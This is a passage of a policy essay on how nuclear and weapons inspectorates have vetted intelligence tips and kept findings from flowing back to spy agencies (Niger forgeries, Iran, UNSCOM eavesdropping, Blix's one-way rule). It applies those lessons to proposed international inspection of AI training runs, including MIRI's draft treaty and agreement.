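The episode is the best evidence that inspectors can catch a forgery, but it also shows how much they depend on the supplier. Inspectors waited months for the letters, then needed only hours to test them. If the governments had offered only an official's summary of the letters, inspectors would have had no documents to examine. The IAEA's independence also did not ensure that governments acted on its findings. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, then its Director General, reported no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme, and the United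 States invaded Iraq anyway.

### Iran

The Iranian case is harder, because people still disagree about whether some of the evidence is genuine. It began with documents known as the "alleged studies", which appeared to describe work on a nuclear weapon. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, cites a book in which Gareth Porter writes that German intelligence got them in 2004 from a member of an exile group hostile to the Iranian government. ElBaradei doubted them at first, but by early 2008 new information seemed to corroborate them. In November 2011, under his successor Yukiya Amano, the documents formed the core of an IAEA assessment that helped bring about severe European sanctions.

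Jenkins finds factual errors in the material and reasons someone might have invented the corroboration, but concedes there is no proof of fabrication. If the later information came from people who wanted the earlier documents to look true, the IAEA counted one source twice. Outsiders can't check whether this happened, and neither could Iran, which never saw the documents in full.

Israel gave the IAEA a second batch of intelligence in 2018. Its prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced in April that Israeli agents had taken half a ton of secret papers from Iran. In September he complained at the United Nations that the IAEA had not asked Iran a single question about them or demanded to see any new sites. In March and June 2020 the IAEA reported that it had asked Iran about possible undeclared nuclear material and sought access to two places. It mentioned extensive corroboration but did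 not refer directly to the Israeli archive. Iran replied that papers based on "the intelligence services' fabricated information" gave the IAEA no right to ask and Iran no duty to consider the request. In its first vote on a safeguards resolution in almost ten years, the IAEA's Board called on Iran to grant access. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and seven members abstained.

In June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance, and the first Israeli strikes on Iran came the next day. Iran blamed the IAEA's latest report, calling it politically motivated, and suspended cooperation. *Implications of Strikes on Iran’s Nuclear Sites for IAEA Credibility*, from the British defence institute RUSI, distinguishes the Board's political decision from the technical report. The United States, Britain, France and Germany proposed the decision, and the vote was not unanimous. IAEA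 staff wrote the report, repeating concerns that had built up under several Directors General. They described some of Iran's conduct as contrary to its obligations, but reported no credible indication of an ongoing, undeclared and structured nuclear programme. Israel cited its own intelligence as the reason for attacking.

Rauf, the former IAEA official, told Gevorgyan that the pattern recurred in early 2026, when an attack came within days of another report (*IAEA Safeguards Under Pressure*, 2026). He rejects the idea that the reports caused the attacks but understands why observers infer it. Careful checking can keep false claims out of a report, but it gives inspectors no control over how governments use accurate findings.

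### The case for letting the accused answer

Russia has pressed the objection for over a decade. In 2014 Grigory Berdennikov, its representative at the IAEA, argued that agency staff who use anything other than their own inspection data should disclose its source and defend it in open discussion at the Board. He argued that every state should be able to defend itself publicly against false accusations. Maslov and Ustinov apply the same standard to planning inspections as well as to drawing conclusions. They add that Western governments dismiss the idea as micromanagement.

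Russia has an interest in protecting its friends from awkward questions, but the argument doesn't depend on that, and people without that interest make it too. A state that knows only that "information available to the IAEA" suggests secret work at a site can do little more than deny it. If it could see the document, it might show that the letterhead is wrong, that the named engineer was already dead, or that the building was a warehouse at the time. Rauf says suppliers often insist that the IAEA not share their information with the accused state.

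Rauf and Kelley would borrow a procedure from the treaty bodies for chemical weapons and nuclear tests, in which the accusing state presents its evidence to an executive council and the accused state responds. The council can then stop a chemical weapons challenge inspection, or decide whether to authorise an on-site inspection for a suspected nuclear test. This puts the burden of making the case on the accuser instead of the inspectors. However, a government with a source who could easily be exposed, such as an official inside the secret programme, may prefer to withhold its evidence.

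Officials from a country that wanted Iran's nuclear programme halted leaked a graph with bomb calculations, supposedly Iranian, to the Associated Press. Hibbs, a nuclear policy specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, wrote afterwards that the IAEA had probably already seen the graph and argued internally about whether it was real. He warned that if the agency did not vet and handle such material carefully, it would seriously damage its technical and political credibility, and governments would stop cooperating. He observed that in a critical case this credibility rests on the Director General's personal judgement, as when ElBaradei rejected the intelligence on Iraq and Amano accepted the intelligence on Iran.

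### How far the IAEA's reply goes

Amano's standard reply, quoted by Crisis Group, was that the IAEA "does not take any information at face value". He gave it in October 2018 to Netanyahu, who wanted the IAEA to act faster. According to the IAEA's 2014 report, State evaluation groups follow structured methods to minimise bias, under internal oversight.

These checks are a fairly good answer to the fear that inspectors will believe whatever they are given. Inspectors exposed the Niger documents as forgeries, and they took well over a year to act publicly on the Israeli archive, even as Israel complained. But the IAEA admitted in 2009 that it often cannot establish independently whether a tip is true, and that is still the case. The checks also give the accused state no reassurance, because they happen in private.

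The way inspectors use a tip can partly solve this problem. Rauf holds that intelligence may justify asking questions, but that the IAEA needs additional evidence to go further. Suppose that a tip leads inspectors to a workshop, where they take swabs and find uranium particles. Their finding then rests on the swabs rather than the tip, so the accused state can respond without seeing the tip. It can offer an explanation or ask for another sample. Its objection may be correct, because samples can be contaminated in the field or during handling, which is why the IAEA built a clean laboratory.

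Russia's standard, that intelligence must withstand open debate, seems right for conclusions but too strict for choosing where to look. A satellite image might be safe to disclose, but disclosure might endanger an informant, so inspectors would lose many of their best leads if every one had to be debated openly. The 2011 assessment of Iran is the more troubling precedent, because the IAEA put disputed intelligence at the centre of a published judgement. Using intelligence to choose where to look also fails if a state refuses access on the ground that the intelligence is fabricated, as Iran did in 2020, because inspectors then have only the tip and the refusal.

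An easier way to address Hibbs's worry is for the IAEA to publish an account of how it corroborates third-party information, as he asks in later work with American and Russian colleagues. Hibbs and his colleagues note that these internal processes are not particularly sensitive, so the staff could describe them without exposing a source.

### Applying the method to AI

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states. She rates the feasibility of each equivalent by how technically complex it would be, whether it needs international cooperation, who would be willing to adopt it, and how soon it could start. A shared database of public information about AI development rates high because researchers could build it without anyone's consent. Voluntary reports by developers rate in the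 middle. Compulsory inventories of all the hardware in a data centre rate low because no international body exists to demand them.

She also recommends the IAEA's practice of comparing separate streams of information. For AI, these would be open sources, voluntary disclosures, and outside activities such as measurements and inspections. She leaves out tips from other states, which the IAEA counts among its "other" information. An inspectorate that received such tips would have to add the steps for handling them, some of which would transfer more easily than others.

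| Step | For a suspected hidden training run | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | One office logs the tip and the supplier's conditions | Yes |
| Comparison | Inspectors check chip inventories, power use, satellite images and published research | Yes, if somebody has to declare the hardware |
| Questions to the accused | The operator explains what the chips were doing | Only if inspectors secure the records first |
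| Inspection | Inspectors count chips and examine machines | Better during a run than after it |
| Report | The inspectorate states what it can defend | Yes |

The biggest difference between nuclear and AI inspection is in the accounting. Nuclear inspectors treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which a state might make a bomb. If someone removes that much from a store, a good stocktake can reveal the loss. A model's weights are stored in a file, and a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a single drive. Copying the file leaves the original unchanged, so inspectors cannot find the copy by checking the original.

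Inspectors can learn more from compute accounting, the tally of where computing power went, because chips are physical and each can do only so much work in a day. Suppose a data centre declares 20,000 chips. Over six weeks they could supply about 20 million chip-hours (20,000 × 24 × 42). If power records suggest that the chips were busy throughout but the operator's logs show only 14 million chip-hours, inspectors can ask about the other 6 million. This gap is the closest AI equivalent of missing plutonium. But if the operator records a hidden run as work for customers, the logs will still add up to 20 million, so inspectors would need some evidence that the operator did not write to check how the work was labelled.

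Fake evidence also makes tips harder to judge. An intelligence agency might give inspectors a training log and a set of weights, and claim that both came from the hidden run. The log is only text, and anyone who has trained a similar model could write a convincing one without the sort of mistake that exposed the Niger papers as forgeries. The weights are harder to fake, since a capable model must have come from a real training run somewhere. Inspectors could run the model and measure what it can do, but the weights alone probably would not show who trained it or where. An innocent operator also could not easily prove that it had never held them. Inspectors would have to check the agency's material against evidence it did not supply, such as the site's power use or logs that the operator had lodged with an outside body before the accusation.

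AI inspectors would also have less time. Almost two years passed between Netanyahu's announcement and the IAEA's first report on the access dispute, and a six-week training run would have ended long before then. An operator who receives a request for clarification could delete the logs and move the weights the same afternoon. AI inspectors would therefore need to change part of the sequence that nuclear inspectors follow, and obtain copies of the relevant records before revealing what they suspect.

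AI auditors would also need a coherent picture of the world's data centres, like the one inspectors had of Iraq, and no one has yet assembled it. Krawec's database of public information would be a start. The IAEA's version collects news, company announcements, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day correcting the entries for their countries. A similar file on each large data centre, begun years before any accusation, would help auditors recognise a tip that merely repeats old news or contradicts what they already know.

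## Findings that flow back to intelligence agencies, and the one-way rule

Inspectors who follow up a tip usually learn more than whether it was true. They also see how the site is guarded, who works there and what else is inside. An AI inspector looking for one training run would likewise see much of a data centre's other business. An intelligence agency may want these details for reasons unrelated to a treaty. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), which inspected Iraq from 1991 until the end of 1998, is the best-known case of findings flowing back to the agencies that had helped the inspectors. Its successor adopted a one-way rule to prevent this from happening again.

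### Why UNSCOM needed intelligence

After the 1991 Gulf War, Security Council Resolution 687 required Iraq to declare and give up its weapons of mass destruction and its longer-range missiles. UNSCOM had to verify the biological, chemical and missile declarations, and the IAEA the nuclear ones. An embargo on Iraqi oil was supposed to make Iraq declare everything quickly, but Iraq denied having an offensive biological weapons programme until 1995. Scott Ritter, a former US Marine intelligence officer who led UNSCOM's investigation of Iraqi concealment, told Frontline's *Spying on Saddam* that senior Iraqi officials had planned what to hide at meetings in April 1991.

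Charles Duelfer, an American official who became the commission's deputy chairman in 1993, recalls in the Yale-UN Oral History Project's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000) that the first staff did not even have maps. The United States provided maps and briefings, and flew U-2 spy planes over Iraq for the commission without charge. Russia supplied figures on the Scud missiles Iraq had received. Israel offered experts who had studied Iraq's missiles and security services. According to Ritter, when Washington would not lend enough analysts to study the U-2 film, UNSCOM took the film to Israel with American permission.

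Good intelligence was sometimes useless without political support. In July 1992, UNSCOM had a tip that Iraq kept an archive of weapons documents in the agriculture ministry in Baghdad. Iraqi officials refused to let the inspectors in, and Ritter says the Security Council did nothing. The team waited outside until growing crowds and an attempted stabbing forced it to leave. Another team got in weeks later and found empty rooms.

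In August 1995, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had directed many of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq panicked and released a mass of documents, from which UNSCOM concluded that it had missed much. Rolf Ekeus, the Swedish diplomat who chaired the commission until 1997, then approved a dedicated effort to find out how Iraq moved and hid things. This made the inspectors' work much more sensitive, because the units that hid the weapons also guarded the president. Anything inspectors learned about those units could help someone overthrow Saddam Hussein as well as help find a missile.

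### What governments got back

When an interviewer asked Duelfer how much of what UNSCOM learned went back to governments through its staff, he replied, "Frankly, a lot." In his view, by 1995 the commission knew more about what was happening in Iraq than any government did. Many of its experts were on loan from governments and later returned to them. They had all signed contracts that barred them from taking outside instructions or sharing information without permission, but Duelfer had no doubt that many of them shared information anyway.

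UNSCOM also deliberately passed some information back because its inspections depended on it. Russian engineers, for example, could not assess an Iraqi engine without seeing it. In November 1995, Jordan used information from UNSCOM to intercept missile guidance systems on their way to Iraq. Governments that received asylum claims from Iraqis asked Duelfer whether the applicants' stories about weapons work were true, which is how he heard about possible witnesses. UNSCOM would have lost this help if it had been banned from passing any information back.

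Some exchanges were harder to classify. The United States, Canada, Britain and Australia ran an office in Bahrain called Gateway, which offered inspection teams maps, cameras and secure rooms on their way into Iraq. Teams could also stop there on the way out, and UNSCOM let each chief inspector decide what to discuss. Duelfer called this a "murky area" because people who ask for help inevitably reveal something about what they are doing.

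### Two eavesdropping operations

In the mid-1990s, UNSCOM went from assessing other people's intelligence to collecting its own. In an operation called Shake the Tree, it used commercial scanners to listen to the low-powered radios that Iraqi units used to direct the hiding of material from inspectors. Ritter defends such methods as lawful inspection, as long as the people using them answer only to the UN chairman. Duelfer argues that recording radio signals is no different in principle from photographing the same convoys from a U-2. He seems right about the technique, but his argument does not settle who may keep the recordings or what else they may be used for.

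Ekeus and his successor, the Australian diplomat Richard Butler, knew about Shake the Tree. In March 1999, the *Washington Post* reported that the United States had hidden another operation from both of them (Gellman, 1999). UNSCOM had cameras at many of the more than 300 Iraqi sites it monitored. Inspectors at first drove out to collect the tapes, but from March 1996 a chain of radio relays sent the pictures to Baghdad. According to Gellman's sources, the American technicians who installed and maintained the relays were intelligence operatives, and they had hidden antennas inside the relays that could intercept the Iraqi army's microwave links.

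| | Shake the Tree | Hidden antennas |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Commercial radio scanners | Antennas inside UNSCOM's camera relays |
| Target | Radio messages about hiding weapons material | Ordinary messages between army commanders and their units |
| Did UNSCOM's chairmen know? | Yes | No |
| Value to UNSCOM | Evidence of how Iraq concealed things | None |
| US government's public position in 1999 | Confirmed | Neither confirmed nor denied |

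Gellman's sources said that American agencies did not want to depend on a multinational body that might stop operating. The agencies had considered that discovery could discredit international arms control, but thought it so unlikely that the risk was worth taking. They appear to have been too confident, because UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained radio bursts when U-2s flew over, and an Iranian agent in Baghdad told Tehran about something similar. Britain intercepted the agent's message and asked its American counterparts about it in May 1997, but got no explanation.

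### What officials confirmed and denied

The *Washington Post* and the *Boston Globe* disclosed Shake the Tree in January 1999, and the US government confirmed it that month. Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that US officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a byproduct of the search for weapons. The officials denied working with UNSCOM to undermine the Iraqi government. Lippman and Goshko pointed out that this wording did not rule out information that served both purposes. Butler denied that UNSCOM had spied for anybody or helped others to do so.

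Officials were more guarded about the hidden antennas. In January, one had told reporters that everyone the United States placed on UNSCOM worked for UNSCOM, although the United States debriefed them afterwards. By March, spokesmen for the CIA, the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department would no longer repeat a categorical denial. Ekeus did not believe the report, because Iraqi technicians were always dismantling the relay stations and should have found anything that didn't belong. Butler privately said that if it was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers".

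The evidence for the hidden antennas is therefore strong but incomplete. Gellman had documents and accounts from several officials, including one with direct knowledge, but none of them spoke on the record. His sources also said that the CIA had told Duelfer about the operation so that UNSCOM's staff would not interfere with it. Duelfer did not return Gellman's calls. When his interviewer asked in 2000 whether governments had placed spies on the staff, he answered that UNSCOM itself had asked for the people it got. But UNSCOM often asked only for certain skills, and the government then chose the person. If UNSCOM requested a radio engineer, an intelligence service could have sent one of its own.

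Another accusation is that the United States used inspection data to choose its targets in December 1998, when it and Britain bombed Iraq immediately after the inspectors had left. Blix considered the fear of such use reasonable. In *Seeking the Truth* (Powell 2004), he describes Saddam Hussein's worry that inspectors would tell foreign agencies where his conventional weapons were. The evidence that the United States used inspection data this way is circumstantial. Gellman reported that the intercepted messages were of considerable value to US military planners. Blix says in Arms Control Today's *Anticipating Inspections* that the bombing apparently hit several missile factories. UNSCOM had monitored sites of that kind. However, Duelfer thought the Americans chose targets largely from images of buildings, which they could have taken without inspectors. Gellman's sources also said that the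 eavesdropping had stopped before the inspectors left.

### How much damage the spying did

Iraq kept inspectors out of the agriculture ministry in 1992, more than three years before the camera relays existed, so spying did not start its obstruction. The newspaper reports did not end the inspections either, since they appeared after the inspectors had left. *Iraq* (Squassoni, 2003), a report for the US Congress, attributes much of UNSCOM's decline to divisions in the Security Council and "sanctions fatigue", the Council's weakening will to keep sanctions in place. In October 1997, China, France and Russia abstained on UNSCOM's finding that Iraq was denying access, and within days Iraq demanded that American staff leave.

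Duelfer sees an earlier turning point in 1996, when Ekeus agreed that inspectors would wait for a senior Iraqi official before entering any site Iraq called sensitive. He thinks Iraq gave up on the process in August 1998 because it no longer believed the United States would agree to ease the restrictions. More fundamentally, he doubts a coalition can stay united long enough to make a determined government give up weapons it wants to keep.

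But the intelligence work made these divisions worse. UNSCOM limited who knew about its surprise inspections, and Duelfer believed that this made Russia and France feel threatened. Iraq had also complained for years that the inspectors were spies. After American newspapers showed that the complaint was partly true, UNSCOM could hardly dismiss it as propaganda. Gellman concluded that the deceptions "eventually helped destroy the special commission", and the evidence better supports calling them a contributing cause than the sole cause.

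Butler worried that the affair would also discredit inspections elsewhere. The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, replied that UNSCOM was not a precedent because other arms control arrangements are voluntary. If anything, that makes the problem worse, because a state that joins a treaty voluntarily can refuse inspectors if it expects them to spy, while Iraq had lost a war and had to admit them.

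The disclosures had their clearest effect on what replaced UNSCOM. In March 1999, a UN panel led by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim recommended monitoring at least as intrusive as before. It also advised UNSCOM to use UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible, and to use inspections only for the purposes set out in the Council's resolutions. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* links this advice to the spying reports. It also notes that 14 of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM or the IAEA, so even people from the inspectorates saw a need for change.

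### Blix's one-way rule

In December 1999, Security Council Resolution 1284 created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) in UNSCOM's place. Blix, who had left the IAEA two years earlier, became its head. In June 2000 he told Arms Control Today that he would handle intelligence as he had at the IAEA:

- One specialist would receive all the intelligence, and only he and Blix could see it without further permission.
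- The supplier would decide whether anyone else could see it, and whether inspectors could use it to plan a visit or ask a question.
- Suppliers would get nothing in return.
- Blix would expel anyone he found working for another agency.

Blix had the impression that intelligence had entered UNSCOM through many inlets and been handled by different groups. Using one channel reassured suppliers that their secrets would not circulate, and made one specialist responsible for examining every tip critically. Blix thought this essential because disinformation was almost as common as valid information. UNMOVIC planned to send tips that passed the specialist's checks to the chief of operations, and then to the chief inspector for that kind of weapon. Blix also stopped using Gateway and had teams travel through Cyprus.

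Resolution 1284 required UNMOVIC's staff to be international civil servants under UN contracts, but it is less clear how much this changed. In Arms Control Today's *Shifting Priorities* (2000), Ekeus points out that UNSCOM's loaned staff had accepted the same obligations as other UN field staff. Duelfer thought loans made discipline easier. If a loaned inspector leaked, UNSCOM could phone his government and have him home in two days. A UN employee could appeal, and the commission might then need a secret source to prove its case. For example, Kamel told UNSCOM that Iraq was paying one of the commission's translators, but an appeal would have set a defector's word against the translator's denial. But a loaned inspector expects to return to a job with the government that lent him, so he has more reason to please it.

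UNMOVIC reported to the Security Council through the UN Secretary-General. In November 2002, Resolution 1441 strengthened the inspectors' rights and committed the Council to meet if they reported a violation. The United States and Britain, the main suppliers of tips, have permanent seats on the Council, so they received the findings despite the one-way rule. But Russia, China and the other members received the same reports, which covered only prohibited weapons. Blix said his inspectors had no business finding out where Saddam Hussein was or where Iraq kept its anti-aircraft guns.

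In practice, the one-way rule allowed a little information to flow back to intelligence suppliers. Blix expected to tell them what he was interested in, which would also show them roughly what inspectors didn't know. He later acknowledged that his staff had probably told suppliers whether a tip had led to anything, and he thought this was reasonable. Such feedback reveals little, and an agency needs it to judge its sources. UNMOVIC's experience is therefore evidence about a rule that allows limited feedback, not a complete ban.

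### The rule in use, 2002–03

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. Some Americans doubted the new arrangements would work. Squassoni warned that the rules on sharing intelligence and recruiting inspectors "may hinder inspections", and the Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS) argued that two-way sharing had been critical to many successful inspections in the 1990s. According to Britain's Iraq Inquiry, British officials advised Prime Minister Tony Blair to offer Blix intelligence support and respect his independence, but also to tell him that UNMOVIC needed to "bolster its credibility with some in the US". None of this was official American opposition to the one-way rule. In *Verifying Arms Control Agreements*, a June 2003 interview in Arms Control Today, Blix says senior American officials supported his work and the hostile stories in the press came from lower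 down.

Agencies will supply tips under a one-way rule even though they get nothing back, at least when their governments badly want something found. Blix received little intelligence at first, and he asked the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, and the national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, for more. He received more after the Council adopted Resolution 1441 and President George W. Bush met him and ElBaradei. From about January 2003, Blix had no complaint about the number of suggested sites.

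According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix reported early in 2003 about 300 inspections at more than 230 sites, 20 of them not previously inspected. By mid-March, UNMOVIC and the IAEA together had carried out 750 inspections at 550 sites, according to Squassoni. In the June 2003 interview, Blix said that inspectors had gone to "a lot of sites" on the advice of intelligence agencies and found something in only three cases, none involving weapons of mass destruction. One tip led to a stash of documents that Iraq should have declared, and inspectors also found illegally imported engines. Blix did not say how many suggested sites they visited, so his account does not give a success rate.

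Even a precise rate would not measure how much the one-way rule hindered inspectors, because Iraq had destroyed its prohibited weapons in 1991 and no intelligence relationship could have led them to a hidden stockpile. The poor results are evidence about the quality of the tips, and they gave Blix a reason to doubt those who supplied them. In February 2003 he told both Blair and Rice that his faith in intelligence had weakened, though he still thought Iraq had prohibited items. The inspectors left on 18 March, two days before the invasion.

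UNMOVIC had better access than UNSCOM. Blix said Iraq never denied its inspectors entry to a site. Greater trust in their independence may have helped, but Blix thought Iraq had let them in mainly because of the American military build-up. The threat of invasion is enough to explain most of the cooperation, so it is hard to tell whether the one-way rule contributed anything.

### What the rule cannot prevent

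Suppliers can still steer inspectors by choosing which tips to send. Under Blix's rule, they could also give him a tip and forbid him to act on it. Iraqi officials suspected the United States of something similar in the early 1990s, when UNSCOM asked few questions about biological weapons. They thought Washington was withholding information to prolong the sanctions. Duelfer's explanation is that UNSCOM had overlooked the subject and had no full-time biologist until 1994, which would have looked the same to the Iraqis.

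Using several suppliers of intelligence reduces the danger. Ritter says that Israeli help kept UNSCOM going when American help fell short, and that some officials in Washington disliked losing control of what the inspectors knew. But Israel was also hostile to Iraq, so its tips might well have had similar gaps. Blix held that critical examination mattered more than the source of the intelligence, but inspectors can't discover what an agency withheld by examining the tips it sent.

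A one-way rule also does not stop agents from joining the team. Blix could only expel those he knew about, and the technicians in Gellman's account had excellent cover because they actually built the camera system. A critic quoted by the Institute for Public Accuracy warned that the United States might take over UNMOVIC as well, and noted that the US had supplied 30 inspectors, more than any other country. The inspectors' nationality does not show that they were disloyal. But as Duelfer explained, people who understand ballistic missiles mostly work for governments' national security establishments, so an inspectorate has to recruit them from there. It can at least check donated equipment before using it, since UN contracts alone would not have revealed an antenna inside a relay station.

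Finally, a supplier can often work out the result of a tip without being told. An agency that reports a suspicious bunker can watch by satellite as UN vehicles arrive, stay for an hour and drive away. If the Council doesn't soon hear of a weapon, the agency can infer that inspectors found none. The agency could also send a tip about a bunker that interested it for military reasons, so that inspectors would search it. Blix's specialist might catch such a request if the site had no plausible link to prohibited weapons, but many military sites have such a link.

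Intelligence agencies can also learn from the inspectors' own surveillance. Duelfer describes arranging for a U-2 to fly over during an inspection so that UNSCOM could see Iraqi convoys forming to avoid the inspectors. The United States flew the plane, so it could learn how Iraqi forces reacted without a report from UNSCOM. By mid-February 2003, Iraq had accepted U-2 flights for UNMOVIC too. Inspectors could make their visits harder to interpret by waiting several weeks after each tip and by reporting results for whole regions instead of single sites. But if the tip was true, the delay would give the accused state time to empty the site.

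## Intelligence sharing in proposals for international AI inspection

A limited search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no AI governance proposal that adopts Blix's one-way rule, which would let intelligence agencies inform inspectors but forbid inspectors to report back to them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) envisages an International AI Agency that would monitor and inspect, and cites the IAEA's mix of on-site inspections and information from countries. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would break Blix's rule by requiring its technical body to give everything it learns to the United States and China, whose agencies would probably supply many of the tips.

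The agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt work on *superintelligence* (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until someone can build it safely. MIRI's earlier draft treaty, from 2025, handled information quite differently.

### MIRI's two drafts

The treaty would create an international agency with its own inspectors. Under Article III, a 15-member Executive Council would oversee the agency, with seats for the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. Under Article X, states would send the agency's Information Consolidation division what their satellites and spies had found, and whistleblowers (insiders who report violations) could write to it directly and anonymously.

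Any member state could then request a challenge inspection of a suspected site, and the division's analysis could also prompt one. A majority of the Council would have to approve the inspection, and no single member could block it. The accused state would have to open the site within 24 hours, but would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. Inspectors would give the Council only information relevant to the treaty.

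This rule limits what inspectors may report but doesn't restrict who receives it. A government with a Council seat could supply a tip and later read the result, much as the United States and Britain could under Blix.

The November 2025 agreement keeps the 24 hours and the limit of 20, but changes who is in charge. Its Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China, and both must approve every challenge inspection. The technical body must give both governments "all information it receives or generates", including declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, to support their separate verification efforts. It may not filter or withhold anything.

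### Why MIRI changed the design

MIRI's commentary gives several reasons for relying on the two governments. They do not trust each other, so MIRI expects each to insist on its own analysis of whether the other is complying. Separate efforts also help because one may catch what another misses. A council of two can change the rules faster than a larger one. MIRI also thinks that giving an international body enough intelligence capability of its own would be unprecedented, and that it is unnecessary because states already have strong reasons to watch for superintelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that states have spent decades building these capabilities, and that an international agency with the power to spy would expose those states to new risks.

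Most of these are reasons to let states collect the intelligence, but they don't explain why the technical body should send everything back. The best argument for that is that the United States and China mistrust each other. If the body's staff chose what to pass on, Washington might suspect that a Chinese official had left out a power log, and Beijing might suspect an American official of the same. Sending everything reduces that suspicion, but it also gives two rival governments information about every other member's data centres.

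The agreement contains a narrower alternative in its procedure for reviewing declared training runs. Staff see a run's code and data under supervision, with logs of who viewed what and safeguards against copying. American and Chinese analysts could examine inspection records under the same conditions.

The unfiltered feed also conflicts with other clauses. The technical body must protect state and commercial secrets, may give states only a summary of its tests on a model, and must not reveal a whistleblower's identity unless strictly necessary. The text does not specify which clause prevails. If a Chinese engineer told the technical body about a secret training run in China, a feed with no exceptions would pass her report to her own government. MIRI offers the text as an illustration for negotiators to revise, and they could easily add an exception for whistleblowers. But engineers would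 have to know about the exception and trust it before they took the risk of reporting.

Return flow is also more dangerous under this agreement because members may, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb hardware to stop someone from building superintelligence. MIRI cites the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 as a precedent. A record of where a site keeps its chips and power equipment would help members plan such an attack, so a state might resist inspections even if it had nothing to hide.

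### One satellite image under three sets of rules

Suppose an American satellite photographs a building in another member state. It has the cooling equipment and power lines of a large data centre, but nobody has declared it. Analysts think it holds 5,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that the agreement uses as its unit of computing capacity. The agreement bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. An H100 can do about 989 trillion operations a second, so at half that speed the building could reach the limit in less than five days:

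10^24 ÷ (5,000 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.5) ≈ 404,000 seconds, or 4.7 days

The third column below shows a strict one-way rule, under which suppliers would not get even the limited feedback that Blix's staff probably gave.

| | Draft treaty | November agreement | Strict one-way rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the image? | The Information Consolidation division | The technical body, which passes it to the US and China | One official at the inspectorate |
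| Who decides on a visit? | A majority of the Council | The US and China together | The head of the inspectorate |
| When does the accused state find out? | Up to 24 hours before entry, or earlier if it has a Council seat | Up to 24 hours before entry, or earlier if it has a Council seat | When inspectors ask to enter |
| What does the US learn from the visit? | What inspectors consider pertinent | Everything the technical body holds | The published finding |
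| What does China learn from the visit? | The same as the US | The same as the US | The same as the US, at the same time |

Under the treaty, Council members would learn that the site was under suspicion by the time they voted, though the draft does not specify whether they would see the image or only a summary. An ally of the accused state could then warn it. Once the agency called the inspection, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. These measures would make it hard to drive away with the chips but would not stop the operator from sending a model's weights out over the internet. The accused state might also discover who had requested the visit, because both it and the requesting state have to approve the inspectors.

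Under the agreement, the United States would have to decide whether to share the image with China. A sharp image would reveal the satellite's capabilities to Chinese analysts, so American officials might blur it or withhold it. If the building were in China, the tip would go to the accused government, which could then block the inspection. The United States could still raise a formal concern, but China would have five days to clarify the matter, and the training run could finish in that time. Other members might not be told, since the agreement guarantees the feed only to the United States and China.

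Under a strict one-way rule, the receiving official would compare the image with other evidence, as the IAEA does, and the head of the inspectorate would decide whether to visit the site. Governments would have to grant that power in advance, because a vote on each visit would reveal the plan to the supplier of the image and perhaps to the accused. Afterwards, American and Chinese officials would read the same finding as everyone else, for example that the site held about 5,000 undeclared chips, but would not get floor plans, customer lists or interview notes. The United States could still watch the visit by satellite.

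MIRI's treaty would be easier to combine with a one-way rule than its agreement would, because the treaty's inspectors work for the agency. The agreement relies on the governments that such a rule is meant to keep at a distance.

### Who inspects under existing treaties

A firewall between inspectors and intelligence agencies makes sense only if they work for different employers. Under most arms control treaties, both have worked for the same government. The Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University keeps a database of 99 verification mechanisms from agreements made between 1959 and 2015, and two teams analysed it at a research sprint in April 2026. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) gives the number of treaties as 33 and *Who Watches?* (Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues) gives it as 31, but their percentages agree.

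States inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms (95%) in bilateral agreements, compared with 53% of those in multilateral agreements. A body created by the treaty carries out another 26% of the multilateral mechanisms, and an existing outside body carries out the remaining 21%. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the number of states involved, since two states can manage mutual inspections but hundreds would struggle to coordinate them. They also think a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political.

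MIRI cites the US–Soviet missile treaties as precedents for its proposed agreement. Under those treaties, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Their job was to inform their own governments, so a one-way rule would have defeated the purpose. Having inspectors report to their own governments is fair between two states that inspect each other on equal terms, but less fair to a country such as Japan or France, which would open its data centres to inspection without a guarantee of receiving information itself.

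Both MIRI drafts also forbid states from interfering with each other's *national technical means*, the satellites and other surveillance tools they use to check compliance. All ten such clauses in the Uppsala data are in bilateral treaties, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a multilateral AI treaty that protected these tools would be new. But MIRI finds similar language in the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which is multilateral, so the count may depend on how the researchers classified clauses.

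Chennery and colleagues also looked at 13 inspections that respond to a challenge. Institutional bodies carry out 9 of them, although they run only 21% of all the mechanisms. By these figures, about 43% of institutional mechanisms involve a challenge, compared with about 5% of those in which states inspect each other. Chennery and colleagues infer that an institution's credibility matters most when relations are hostile. That is plausible, but the sample is small, and the data don't show whether the institutional inspections were more successful. Chennery and colleagues recommend that governments oversee labs under bilateral agreements for now, while they lay the groundwork for an international inspectorate.

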